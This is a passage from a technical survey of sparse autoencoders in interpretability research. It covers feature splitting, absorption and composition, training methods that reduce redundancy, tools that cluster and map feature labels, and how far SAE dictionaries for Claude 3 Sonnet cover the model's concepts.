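In a larger dictionary, one broad feature may become several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The smallest dictionary has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. The language model was the same each time, so the increase doesn't measure how much the model knows about the city.

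Splitting happens because narrower features can reconstruct the activity more accurately. For example, texts about San Francisco's weather, its restaurants and its history might produce slightly different activity. Three directions can fit these kinds of text better than a single compromise direction. The SAE still needs only one of the three at a time, so the sparsity penalty hardly changes.

Splitting can therefore greatly inflate a count of concepts. About 2% of features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, which leaves roughly 1 million and 12 million live features. This is an increase of about eleven times, the same as for San Francisco. If every feature had split this much, splitting would account for the whole increase without any new broad concepts, but the largest dictionary does contain some, such as individual chemical elements that had no feature of their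 own in a smaller dictionary.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In one 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a small classifier to recognise the letter from the best single feature, then from the best two, and so on. If adding the second feature makes the classifier much more accurate, the concept is probably divided between them.

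They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, because both features are easy to find and the distinction may be useful. Anyone cataloguing concepts still has to decide whether "starts with L" counts as one concept or two.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for female names and another for the name "Lily". The first may fail to activate on "Lily" while activating on every other female name. Its strongest examples would be names such as "Emma" and "Sarah", so an explainer would label it "female names" and the catalogue would not mention the exception.

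The sparsity penalty encourages features for specific concepts to carry general ones too. Suppose the model represents "female name" and "Lily" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present when it reads "Lily". Two separate features reconstruct this activity with a penalty of 2λ. If the Lily feature's decoder vector is instead the sum of both directions, with length √2, that feature can reconstruct the activity alone. The penalty falls to √2λ, or about 1.41λ, with no loss of accuracy. Under TopK, the change frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

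Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a small simulation with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that one concept appeared only together with a second, more general one, the feature for the general concept was inactive whenever the feature for the specific concept was active. The two unrelated concepts were unaffected.

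The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with "S" and activated on most of them, but not on "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activity.

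Ablation supported this account. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", switching off the "short" feature had a far larger effect than switching off any other. The effect disappeared if they had first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

Absorption affects the labels more than the number of features. The dictionary still has one feature for "starts with S" and one for "short", but the "starts with S" label overstates what its feature detects, and the "short" label leaves out part of what its feature does.

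Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the sparsity did not solve the problem. First-letter features tended to miss more words in sparser SAEs and to activate on more words with the wrong letter in denser ones.

### Composition

A larger dictionary may also combine concepts that a smaller one keeps separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six features, one for each colour and shape, but then needs two active features for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so only one needs to be active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

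The larger dictionary contains no new information, but it has nine features instead of six. With ten colours and ten shapes, the number of features would rise from 20 to 100. The general concepts also become harder to find, since no single feature in the larger dictionary means "blue". A search for that word would return "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle".

### Is there a correct number of features?

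If SAEs found a model's true basic concepts, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, each as a feature that can't be broken down further. Leask and colleagues tested both predictions.

One study tested whether small dictionaries were complete by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. For each feature in the larger SAE, it found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. Features with a similarity below 0.7 counted as new, and the rest as versions of something the smaller SAE already represented.

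They based this threshold on an experiment called stitching, in which they added features one at a time from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error because they supplied missing information. Features above 0.7 tended to increase it because the combined SAE then included the same information twice. They could fix this by removing the similar features from the smaller SAE when they added the new versions.

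When the SAE's dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one (43%) were new. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had similarities to it of only about 0.3. On text that activated this feature, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information about the phrase.

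The other 879 features resembled features in the smaller dictionary. Some resulted from splitting, but others resembled several of those features at once, which suggests composition.

To test whether large features could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. It was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts related to scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". The parts of a "rugby" feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with "R".

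These breakdowns are informative but incomplete. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the wrong options were random features, so a rough description would often have been enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so "Einstein" may contain information that its listed parts don't.

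The parts closely resembled features from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. Enlarging a dictionary thus adds concepts that a smaller one misses, but it also makes the features less simple by combining concepts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They leave open whether such a list exists and whether another method could find it. They tested only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

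The number of features that count as new also depends on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. A statement such as "this layer has 12,000 concepts" therefore means little without the dictionary's size and the rule for merging features.

A concept may correspond to several features that are active together, which Zhang and colleagues give as another reason not to equate features with concepts. Ten features, taken singly or in pairs, give 10 + 45 = 55 possible combinations, although some may never occur or may be meaningless.

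They also prove that making the dictionary larger can't separate every concept. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features are all active can't have a hole in it. If the activity for other animals surrounds the activity for dogs, no such combination of features can pick out "animals other than dogs".

### Training dictionaries with less repetition

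Matryoshka autoencoders train several nested dictionaries. The first group of features has to reconstruct the activity alone, then together with the second group, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first group is too small to have a feature for every name, so its "female names" feature has to respond to "Lily" as well. Later groups can add details without taking over that role. The nesting orders features from broad to narrow, but unlike tree-structured dictionaries, it doesn't record which narrow feature belongs under which broad one.

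Another approach adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that ordinary sparsity penalties encourage splitting and absorption because they consider each input separately. Their method, usually written C²R, adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C^2R}} = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2 \right)$$

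*F* is the number of features, and *j*(*i*) is the feature whose decoder direction is most similar to that of feature *i*. $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero. $Z_i$ is the vector of feature *i*'s activations on every input in the batch, and $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose one feature activates with strength 1 on each of four inputs. Its ordinary penalty is 4, and the length of its list of activations is √4, or 2. If two similar features split the four inputs evenly, the ordinary penalty is still 4, but the lengths add up to √2 + √2, or about 2.83. The new penalty therefore favours a single feature. For features with perpendicular directions, $\rho_i$ is zero and the new penalty has no effect.

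Jin and colleagues compared C²R with Matryoshka and with OrtSAE, which directly penalises similar decoder directions. All three build on BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch instead of for each input. The table shows averages over five training runs, with 65,536 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Similarity to nearest feature | Absorption | Features per first letter | Output preserved |
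|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 19.1% | 1.10 | 96.21% |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 3.6% | 1.07 | 95.97% |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 8.2% | 1.06 | 96.15% |
| C²R | 0.099 | 6.6% | 1.04 | 96.28% |

The first measure is the nearest-neighbour average that Dreyer and colleagues use, applied to decoder directions instead of image embeddings. Jin and colleagues treat it as a measure of composition. The last column shows how well the language model still predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activity. A score of 100% means no change, and 0% is as bad as setting the activity to zero.

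Matryoshka reduced absorption the most, to less than a fifth of the BatchTopK rate. It also distorted the model's output about 6% more than BatchTopK did (4.03% short of perfect, compared with 3.79%), though in a single run on a later layer it preserved the output slightly better.

On this layer, C²R reduced absorption by about two-thirds without measurably worsening reconstruction. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, it scored slightly below BatchTopK (98.74% against 98.89%). In one set of runs, doubling the strength of the penalty reduced absorption from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of output preserved fell from 96.3% to 95.2%.

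The evidence on composition and splitting is weaker. Both OrtSAE and C²R directly discourage similar directions, so their low scores in the first column partly result from this design. The splitting scores cover only 26 letters, and the difference between BatchTopK and C²R is one or two extra features across all of them. The uncertainty ranges of these two scores overlap.

Jin and colleagues also prove that their penalty discourages splitting and absorption under a condition that held for 88% of the absorption cases they checked. They caution that C²R may suppress features that have similar directions but represent different things.

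A third approach looks for a small set of features that remain useful each time an SAE is trained. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, repeat the following steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE.
2. Score each feature in its smallest dictionary by how much it affects the language model's next-word predictions.
3. Keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score.
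4. Start a new SAE with the encoder directions of those features fixed and everything else reset.

For step 2, they multiply a feature's activation by how sensitive the prediction error is to a small change along the feature's decoder direction. They then take the 99th percentile of this product over many tokens, which favours features that repeatedly have a large effect.

After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, a core of 197 features had survived both of the last two selections, about 0.3% of a dictionary of 65,000. The researchers then trained another SAE with a core of 197 random directions. The random core's activity fell towards zero during training, while the selected core remained in use, which suggests that the selected directions are useful for reconstruction.

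SAEs built around this core matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in several tests, especially on absorption. But label scores dropped sharply at the sparsest settings. The selection also worked well only at intermediate sparsity. With few active features, little of the core carried over from one round to the next, and with very many active ones, training could collapse.

The effect on reconstruction is hard to isolate because the main version exempts core features from the limit on active features, so any gain in accuracy could come partly from this extra activity. Keeping more features in the core steadily reduced the reconstruction error, although a 90% cut-off explained almost as much variance as keeping every candidate. Finding the core takes seven training runs, but after that a new SAE takes no more compute to train than an ordinary Matryoshka one.

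The 197 features are not a count of the model's main concepts, because the 90% refers only to scores within the smallest dictionary, and requiring features to pass two selections shortened the list further. A core feature's meaning can also change between SAEs, because the method fixes the direction the feature detects, but not the signal strength needed to activate it or what it adds to the reconstruction. A label written for one SAE therefore needs to be checked again in the next.

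## Arranging thousands of labels into an overview people can read

Merging near-copies shortens a catalogue, but a large dictionary still leaves thousands of entries, too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore sort the entries into groups, name the groups and present them as a list, a tree or a map. They have to decide what makes two units belong together, and different criteria produce different overviews of the same model.

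### Four ways to group units

Most methods rely on one of four kinds of similarity.

- Similar labels: a text-embedding model turns each label into a vector, and units with nearby vectors go together.
- Similar directions: two SAE features go together if their decoder directions have a high cosine similarity, which means they add similar things to the layer's activity.
- Similar activation patterns: units go together if the same inputs activate them. Researchers have found modules of features this way in models of single-cell gene activity.
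- Similar effects: units go together if they push the model's output the same way.

Grouping units by label can give different results from grouping them by effect. The two "stripes" units have similar labels, but one supports "zebra" and the other supports "boarfish". Units with different labels can also have similar effects. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". Two features did the most to make the model favour "sad" over "happy" as the next word. One responds to people wanting time to themselves, and the other to grief and crying. Grouping by effect on this answer would put these features together, although their labels differ.

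Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found a case where activation patterns disagree with both labels and directions. They studied a feature of GPT-2 Small that responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". To find narrower features that belong under it, they applied a common rule, which treats feature *c* as a child of feature *p* if *p* is nearly always active when *c* is:

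$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which } p \text{ and } c \text{ are both active}}{\text{number of tokens on which } c \text{ is active}}$$

For example, two of the features that passed respond to particular kinds of time expression, but a third responds to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It passed because the time feature happened to be weakly active on those words, and the rule counts any activation above zero. The time feature's direction, however, matched those of the two time-related features much better than that of the political one.

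Features that are active on many tokens cause the same problem on a larger scale. One feature in the study was active on about 20% of tokens and had no meaning that Cao and colleagues could identify, yet many narrower features had perfect coverage scores with it. A tree built from coverage alone would put all of these narrower features under a meaningless heading.

### Early overviews of image networks

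The first such overviews covered InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues manually sorted the neurons in its early layers into families such as curve detectors. Manual sorting is feasible for a few early layers but not for a dictionary with a million features.

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) had already automated part of the work by summarising the network one class at a time. For every image of a class, the program takes each channel's highest activation and keeps the strongest channels until they account for 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how often each channel was kept. To connect the layers, it records the five channels in the previous layer that contribute most to each channel. A version of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, then picks out the most important channels and connections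 for that class.

The result is a small diagram for each of 1,000 classes. The one for "tench", a freshwater fish, includes a channel for hands holding a fish, which draws on earlier channels for scales, people and fish. The diagrams differ in size. In one late layer, "strawberry" relies on a few channels that matter for most of its images, while "drum" relies on many channels that each matter for fewer images.

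Summit also has a map, but its points are classes, placed near each other if they use similar channels. It can therefore help someone find out what the network uses to recognise a tench, but it doesn't list the network's concepts.

A later system, NeuroCartography, groups the neurons themselves. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes it as putting neurons in the same layer together if the same images activate them, and treating those images as the group's concept.

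Clustering usually assigns each neuron to one group, which suits polysemantic neurons badly. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided this by giving every neuron a score for every group. They arranged a layer's activations in a table *A*, with a row for each neuron and a column for each image, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

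$$A \approx O F, \qquad O, F \geq 0$$

Each row of *O* shows how strongly one neuron belongs to each of *d* groups, and each column of *F* shows the same for one image. The cat-and-car neuron could score highly for both a cat group and a car group. In the ResNet-18 studied, the groups shared fewer neurons in later layers. People still had to name each group by looking at its top images or at the categories those images came from.

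### How Concept Explorer builds a map of labels

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* presents Concept Explorer, a tool that arranges features by the text of their labels. The paper's example is an SAE with 36,864 features, trained on layer 27 of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters.

1. Run 1.7 million sentences through the model and keep the 16 passages that activate each feature most strongly.
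2. Ask GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe what each feature captures.
3. Turn every description into a vector with a text-embedding model.
4. Link each feature to those with the most similar descriptions, giving closer matches a larger weight.
5. Take random walks along these links. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks, which stand for the features around them on a smaller map.
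6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on the landmarks to make smaller maps still. For this, landmarks count as similar if they stand for many of the same features.
7. Draw each level in two dimensions with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar items close together.

In a random walk, the chance of moving from feature *i* to feature *j* is the weight of their link, $p_{ij}$, divided by the total weight of *i*'s links:

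$$T_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_{m} p_{im}}$$

If a feature for full stops has a link of weight 0.6 to a feature for sentence endings and one of weight 0.2 to a feature for commas, the walk moves to sentence endings 75% of the time. The walk often visits features with many close neighbours, so a feature with an unusual description, which has few, rarely becomes a landmark.

A user starts from the smallest map, selects a landmark and opens the part of the next map it represents. In one example, a landmark for symbols and markers represented 20 features. Opening it showed separate groups for programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators. Another cluster, for punctuation, contained a feature for dashes and list markers.

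*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* calls that last feature rare, but also notes that dashes and list markers are frequent in the data. "Rare" on this map therefore means that a feature has an unusual description, and such a feature may still be active in a large share of texts. To find concepts that seldom occur, a user would need to know how often each feature activates, which the map doesn't use.

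The evidence for the tool is this one use case, which its builders carried out. They chose the category names by hand and didn't test whether users find more concepts, or find them faster, than with an ordinary search.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a pilot evaluation of its feature browser, SAEfarer, using the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that measures how easy people find a tool to use. People can find a tool easy to use and still misunderstand the model.

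### How poor labels distort the map

Concept Explorer's descriptions show how labelling errors lead to grouping errors. The prompt marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and GPT5-mini often described the brackets instead of the token. Of the 21 descriptions in the "Markers" category, at least 16 mention double angle brackets.

One feature probably responds to full stops in web addresses, but it is described as responding to a placeholder that people use to hide them. The quoted examples are ordinary addresses in which the prompt had put brackets around the full stop. Another feature is described as responding to bracketed tokens whatever they mean, with examples as different as "un", "cold" and "Climate".

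These features may have little in common apart from the prompt that produced their labels. The map groups them because their descriptions are nearly identical, and the use case then lists placeholder markers among its discoveries. Grouping by decoder direction would avoid this error because it doesn't use the descriptions. Telling the explainer that the brackets aren't part of the text might also help.

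The punctuation category has a different problem, which is that most of its 17 listed descriptions are about the ends of sentences, in slightly different words. One feature captures "sentence-final periods" and another "the sentence-final full stop". The two features could be near-copies, or one could respond to full stops in medical texts and the other to full stops in dialogue. According to one description, its feature is most active when the next sentence starts with a phrase such as "This is because". The other features may have similar specialities that the explainer missed.

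Some descriptions are so broad that they could fit almost any category. Feature 11714, filed under programming, supposedly responds to file extensions, abbreviations and "compact content words" such as "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The feature may be polysemantic, or the explainer may have failed to find what the passages share. Its vector may lie between programming and medicine, much as the vector for the cat-and-car unit lies between cats and cars.

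### Neighbourhoods of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues arranged features by decoder direction, looking at those whose directions were closest to a chosen feature's. The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature were for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still.

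The features near an immunology feature fell into clearer groups than those near "inner conflict". One group was about people with weakened immune systems, and others were about particular diseases, organs, antibodies and vaccines. Features for legal and social immunity formed a separate group, far from the medical ones. Near "inner conflict", balancing trade-offs was still close to legal conflict and far from guilt and reluctance.

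These results suggest that similar directions often represent related concepts, at least near the features the researchers chose to present. The method doesn't depend on how an explainer words its labels, although people still need labels to understand what they are looking at.

A neighbourhood doesn't give an overview, because it shows only what surrounds a feature someone already had in mind and can't reveal a topic nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues describe exploring millions of features as an important open problem.

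### Topics, and names written by a language model

Researchers often use k-means clustering to summarise a whole dictionary as a short list of topics. K-means sorts items into a chosen number of groups by assigning each item to the group with the nearest centre. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses it to merge SAE features into topics, representing each feature by a weighted sum of the embeddings of its associated words, or by its decoder direction if word embeddings aren't available.

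The user chooses how many topics the overview has, and asking for 30 produces 30 whether or not the features fall naturally into that many. The number of topics is therefore not evidence of how many the model has.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, used BERTopic to group feature descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. BERTopic clusters texts by their embeddings and lists the most distinctive words of each cluster. They drew word clouds for layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, which let readers compare the layers at a glance. But if the size of a word reflects how many labels contain it, a concept the sparse autoencoder split into ten features will look more prominent than one with a single feature.

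Liao and colleagues used two language models to describe each feature, because they found that asking one model to summarise the feature's images and texts directly often gave poor results. A vision-language model first described each image, and a larger language model then summarised these descriptions along with the texts.

A language model can also name the groups. Ferrando and colleagues did this for an SAE trained on the image-processing part of Gemma 3. They first dropped features whose best label scored poorly, which left about 5,000 of 7,690 live features. They then embedded the labels, divided them into 30 clusters, and had Gemma 3 27B name each cluster from a random sample of 20 of its labels. The names include "Vehicles", "Clothing", "Trees & Foliage" and "Repeating patterns/textures".

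Thirty names are easy to read, but each one is based on a small sample of labels. An average cluster would have about 167 features, so the model was given 12% of its labels. If ten of the 167 were about something different from the rest, the sample would include none of them about 27% of the time. Even when the sample includes one or two, a short name may not cover them.

The main paper reports no test of the cluster names. One could adapt the detection test for individual labels by giving a scorer a cluster's name and a mixture of labels that the namer didn't see, then asking which ones belong to the cluster. A low score would show that the name is misleading or that the cluster has no common theme.

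The same set of labels was more clearly useful for search. Other researchers had reported that features for depth and perspective were unique to DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues searched the labels for these concepts and found features in Gemma 3's image encoder that seem to match, including one labelled as a blurred background that gives a sense of depth. They describe the finding as anecdotal.

### Building the hierarchy during training

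Cao and colleagues trained SAEs whose features form a tree from the start, whereas the methods so far arrange features after an SAE has learned them. In a Tree SAE, a feature can be active only if its parent is active. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the broad features are trained to reconstruct the activity as well as they can on their own. From time to time, training moves dead features to parents where more detail could reduce the error.

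This design guarantees perfect coverage for every parent and child, so coverage can't show whether the pairs make sense. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find the direction of each child's concept. A pair counted as valid if the decoder directions of both parent and child were among the five most similar to the probe's direction. In tests on GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs than ordinary TopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

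Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time on average, which suggests that they usually cover different cases. In one tree, a general feature had a branch for company names, which then divided into narrower groups. However, Tree SAEs have more dead features than other designs, and some of their pairs still fail the test.

*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second SAE to form the groups. This second SAE takes the first SAE's decoder directions as input, like the meta-SAE that broke "Einstein" into parts. Each first-level feature joins the group of the second-level feature it activates most strongly. In one example, features for trucks and jeeps form a group for vehicles.

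Unlike the meta-SAE, the second SAE trains together with the first:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the first SAE's ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_2$ measures how well the second SAE reconstructs the first one's directions with few active features, and α sets the balance between the two. Training can therefore change the first SAE's features to make them easier to group.

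Zhao and colleagues measured coherence by giving each feature an average image embedding, much as SemanticLens does, and computing the average cosine similarity between features in the same group. The table shows results on ImageNet for Qwen3-VL-4B, another model that handles images and text. Every dictionary has 20,000 features, and a group needs at least two members to count.

| Method | Groups | Median size | Largest group | Share of features in a group | Average coherence |
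|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 143 | 68 | 4,112 | 65.6% | 0.256 |
| Matryoshka | 176 | 3 | 148 | 62.3% | 0.584 |
| Stacked SAE | 249 | 8 | 14 | 10.1% | 0.332 |
| SAE++ | 162 | 4 | 763 | 56.5% | 0.778 |

(A stacked SAE feeds the first SAE's activations into the second, instead of its directions.)

SAE++ has the most coherent groups, and not only because the methods form groups differently. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same clustering program to every dictionary, SAE++ still scored highest, with 0.703 against 0.572 for the runner-up.

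However, the average gives every group equal weight, regardless of size. Half of the 162 groups have four features or fewer. These 81 groups contain at most 324 features, less than 3% of all the features in groups, but they account for half of the weight in the average. The largest group has 763 features, and the average is weak evidence of whether they belong together.

A group can also score highly because its members are near-copies of each other. The median coherence for SAE++ was 0.9999, so in about half of the groups the members have almost identical average images. This is likely for near-copies but unlikely for concepts as different as trucks and jeeps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't penalise duplicates. Some of these groups may therefore be useful mainly for merging redundant features.

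Joint training also improved coherence, which fell from an average of 0.778 to 0.633 when the researchers stopped the second SAE from influencing the first. Part of the neat arrangement therefore comes from how they trained the SAE. This is fine for a readable index, but it makes the hierarchy weaker evidence of how the language model itself organises concepts.

The groups affected the model's output. For ten randomly chosen groups, Zhao and colleagues turned up all the features in a group while the model described images, then used four language models to judge whether the group's concept appeared. It appeared in 71% of descriptions, compared with 60% when they turned up only the group's strongest feature and 11% for random concepts. Turning the group down removed the concept 40% of the time, compared with 34% for the single feature. At least for these ten groups, the features in a group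 seem to push the output toward the same concept.

### What gets lost

In the SAE++ example, 43.5% of the features are in no group of two or more. Some are dead, and others are the only members of their groups. A reader who sees only the 162 groups will miss any concept represented by one of these lone features. K-means instead puts every feature in a group, even those that don't fit anywhere. Ferrando and colleagues' overview leaves out about a third of the live features before clustering because their labels weren't good enough.

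Rare concepts are especially easy to miss in an overview. They tend to have few features, so they seldom become landmarks or form their own clusters, and a cluster name based on a sample may leave them out. Yet someone auditing a model may care more about a single feature for watermarks than about a hundred for dogs. An overview for audits would need a separate list of isolated features. Concept Explorer partly provides this by letting users look for points far from any dense group.

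Maps also distort distances. Suppose the directions of four features all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every pair is then equally far apart, but no flat map can show four points at equal distances. If the map puts them at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs are 41% farther apart than the pairs along the sides, and a reader might conclude that the features in the diagonal pairs are less closely related.

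With thousands of features in hundreds of dimensions, some distortion of this kind is unavoidable. UMAP, which Concept Explorer, Summit and Templeton and colleagues all use, is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together. The distance between two far-apart clusters is therefore poor evidence of how much their concepts differ, and this also applies to SemanticLens's map of animal and transport units. Distances computed from the original vectors avoid this distortion.

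Cluster size can also mislead, because feature splitting adds points to a map even when the language model stays the same. How often a cluster's features are active, or how much of the layer's variance they reproduce, would indicate its importance better than the number of points.

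## What a catalogue leaves out

An overview omits some of a catalogue's entries, and even the full catalogue has gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet is a well-documented example. Templeton and colleagues looked for concepts that the model clearly knew but that had no feature in their three dictionaries. How much the dictionaries seem to miss depends on which kind of coverage one measures.

### Three dictionaries and three kinds of coverage

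| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Dead features have no activating examples, so they can't get a label. Unit coverage is therefore at most 98%, 65% and 35% for the three dictionaries if dead features count as units, but could in principle be 100% for all three if they don't. Some of these features may be rare instead of dead, since the test sample had only 10 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 12 million would stay inactive throughout such a sample about 43% of the time.

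Each dictionary explains at least 65% of the variance in activity, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. The catalogue therefore leaves out up to 35% of that variance, however good the labels are.

Missing concepts may not explain all of this error. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage, the weakening of active features by the sparsity penalty, also does significant harm. But shrinkage would have to be severe to explain this much error by itself. If every feature came out 20% too weak, the reconstruction would miss only 0.2², or 4%, of the variance.

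A dictionary can have a small reconstruction error and still miss many concepts. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a million and changes the activity there by about as much as the activity typically varies. It accounts for about a millionth of the variance, so a dictionary could miss a thousand such concepts and leave only 0.1% of the variance unexplained.

Researchers nevertheless often use reconstruction to judge completeness. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes five requirements for a dictionary, including that it cover every concept, but its benchmark uses reconstruction quality as a proxy for coverage. Measuring coverage directly requires the true list of concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that researchers have this list only for synthetic data they generated from a known dictionary.

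Zhang and Wang also found that activity is concentrated in a few features. In the dictionaries they tested, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. The features with the largest shares of activation tended to be harder to label and more redundant. A catalogue that leaves out poorly labelled features may therefore omit a much larger share of the activity than of the features.

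### Searching for concepts by name

To measure concept coverage, Templeton and colleagues started from lists of related concepts and searched for a feature for each one.

1. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five strongest features and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what activates each one.
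3. A person read the five descriptions and judged whether any of them specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

A description such as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. A search of the largest dictionary found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32. Because the model could list them all, the gap is in the dictionary. No such check was made for the missing ox breeds in ResNet50v2, so that gap could equally be in the model.

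The 60% is rough because the test can err in both directions. It can miss a feature that was only the sixth strongest, that was active on an earlier word, or whose description was too vague. It can also overcount, because a feature for part of a concept counts. For example, a feature for one neighbourhood could count as a feature for the whole borough.

### How common a concept has to be

Larger dictionaries covered more concepts. For example, the two larger ones had a group of earthquake features, while the smallest had nothing similar among the features closest to that group. The concepts that gained a feature tended to be rarer. Chemical elements that appear often in the training data almost always had a feature, while those that hardly ever appear did not.

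Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They found a similar pattern in all four. A concept has even odds of getting its own feature when its frequency is slightly below one over the number of alive features:

$$f_{50\%} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

The largest dictionary has about 12 million alive features, so a concept needs to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens, or slightly less often, to have its own feature. That is about one mention in 90 novels. For the smallest dictionary, the threshold is about once in a million tokens. The largest dictionary covers concepts only about 11 times as rare, despite having 32 times as many features in total.

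By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires about a billion alive features, around 85 times as many as the largest dictionary has. If 65% of features were still dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total.

Covering rarer concepts would also require more training data. Suppose an SAE needs 1,000 examples of a concept to learn a feature for it. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would then require 12 billion tokens of training data, and one that appears once in a billion tokens would require a trillion.

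The rule may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*-th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as common as the first. If a dictionary's *N* features represent the *N* most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts will have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. Templeton and colleagues describe this connection as speculative.

The evidence for the rule comes from concrete things with one-word names and few other meanings. The rule may not apply to abstract concepts such as deception, whose frequency is hard to count. Even simple words caused some errors, because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

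It is also unclear whether how well the SAEs cover a concept depends on how common it is in their training data, in Claude's, or both. The SAEs and Claude were trained on similar text, so a concept that was rare in one dataset was rare in the other. If only the SAE's data matters, researchers could cover a rare subject better by training an SAE on text where it is common. The training data for these three SAEs included no images and no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, although many features responded to images anyway.

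### Concepts that need several features

A concept can lack its own feature and still be present in the reconstructed activity. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Together these could identify New York City, even though searching the labels for its name would find nothing.

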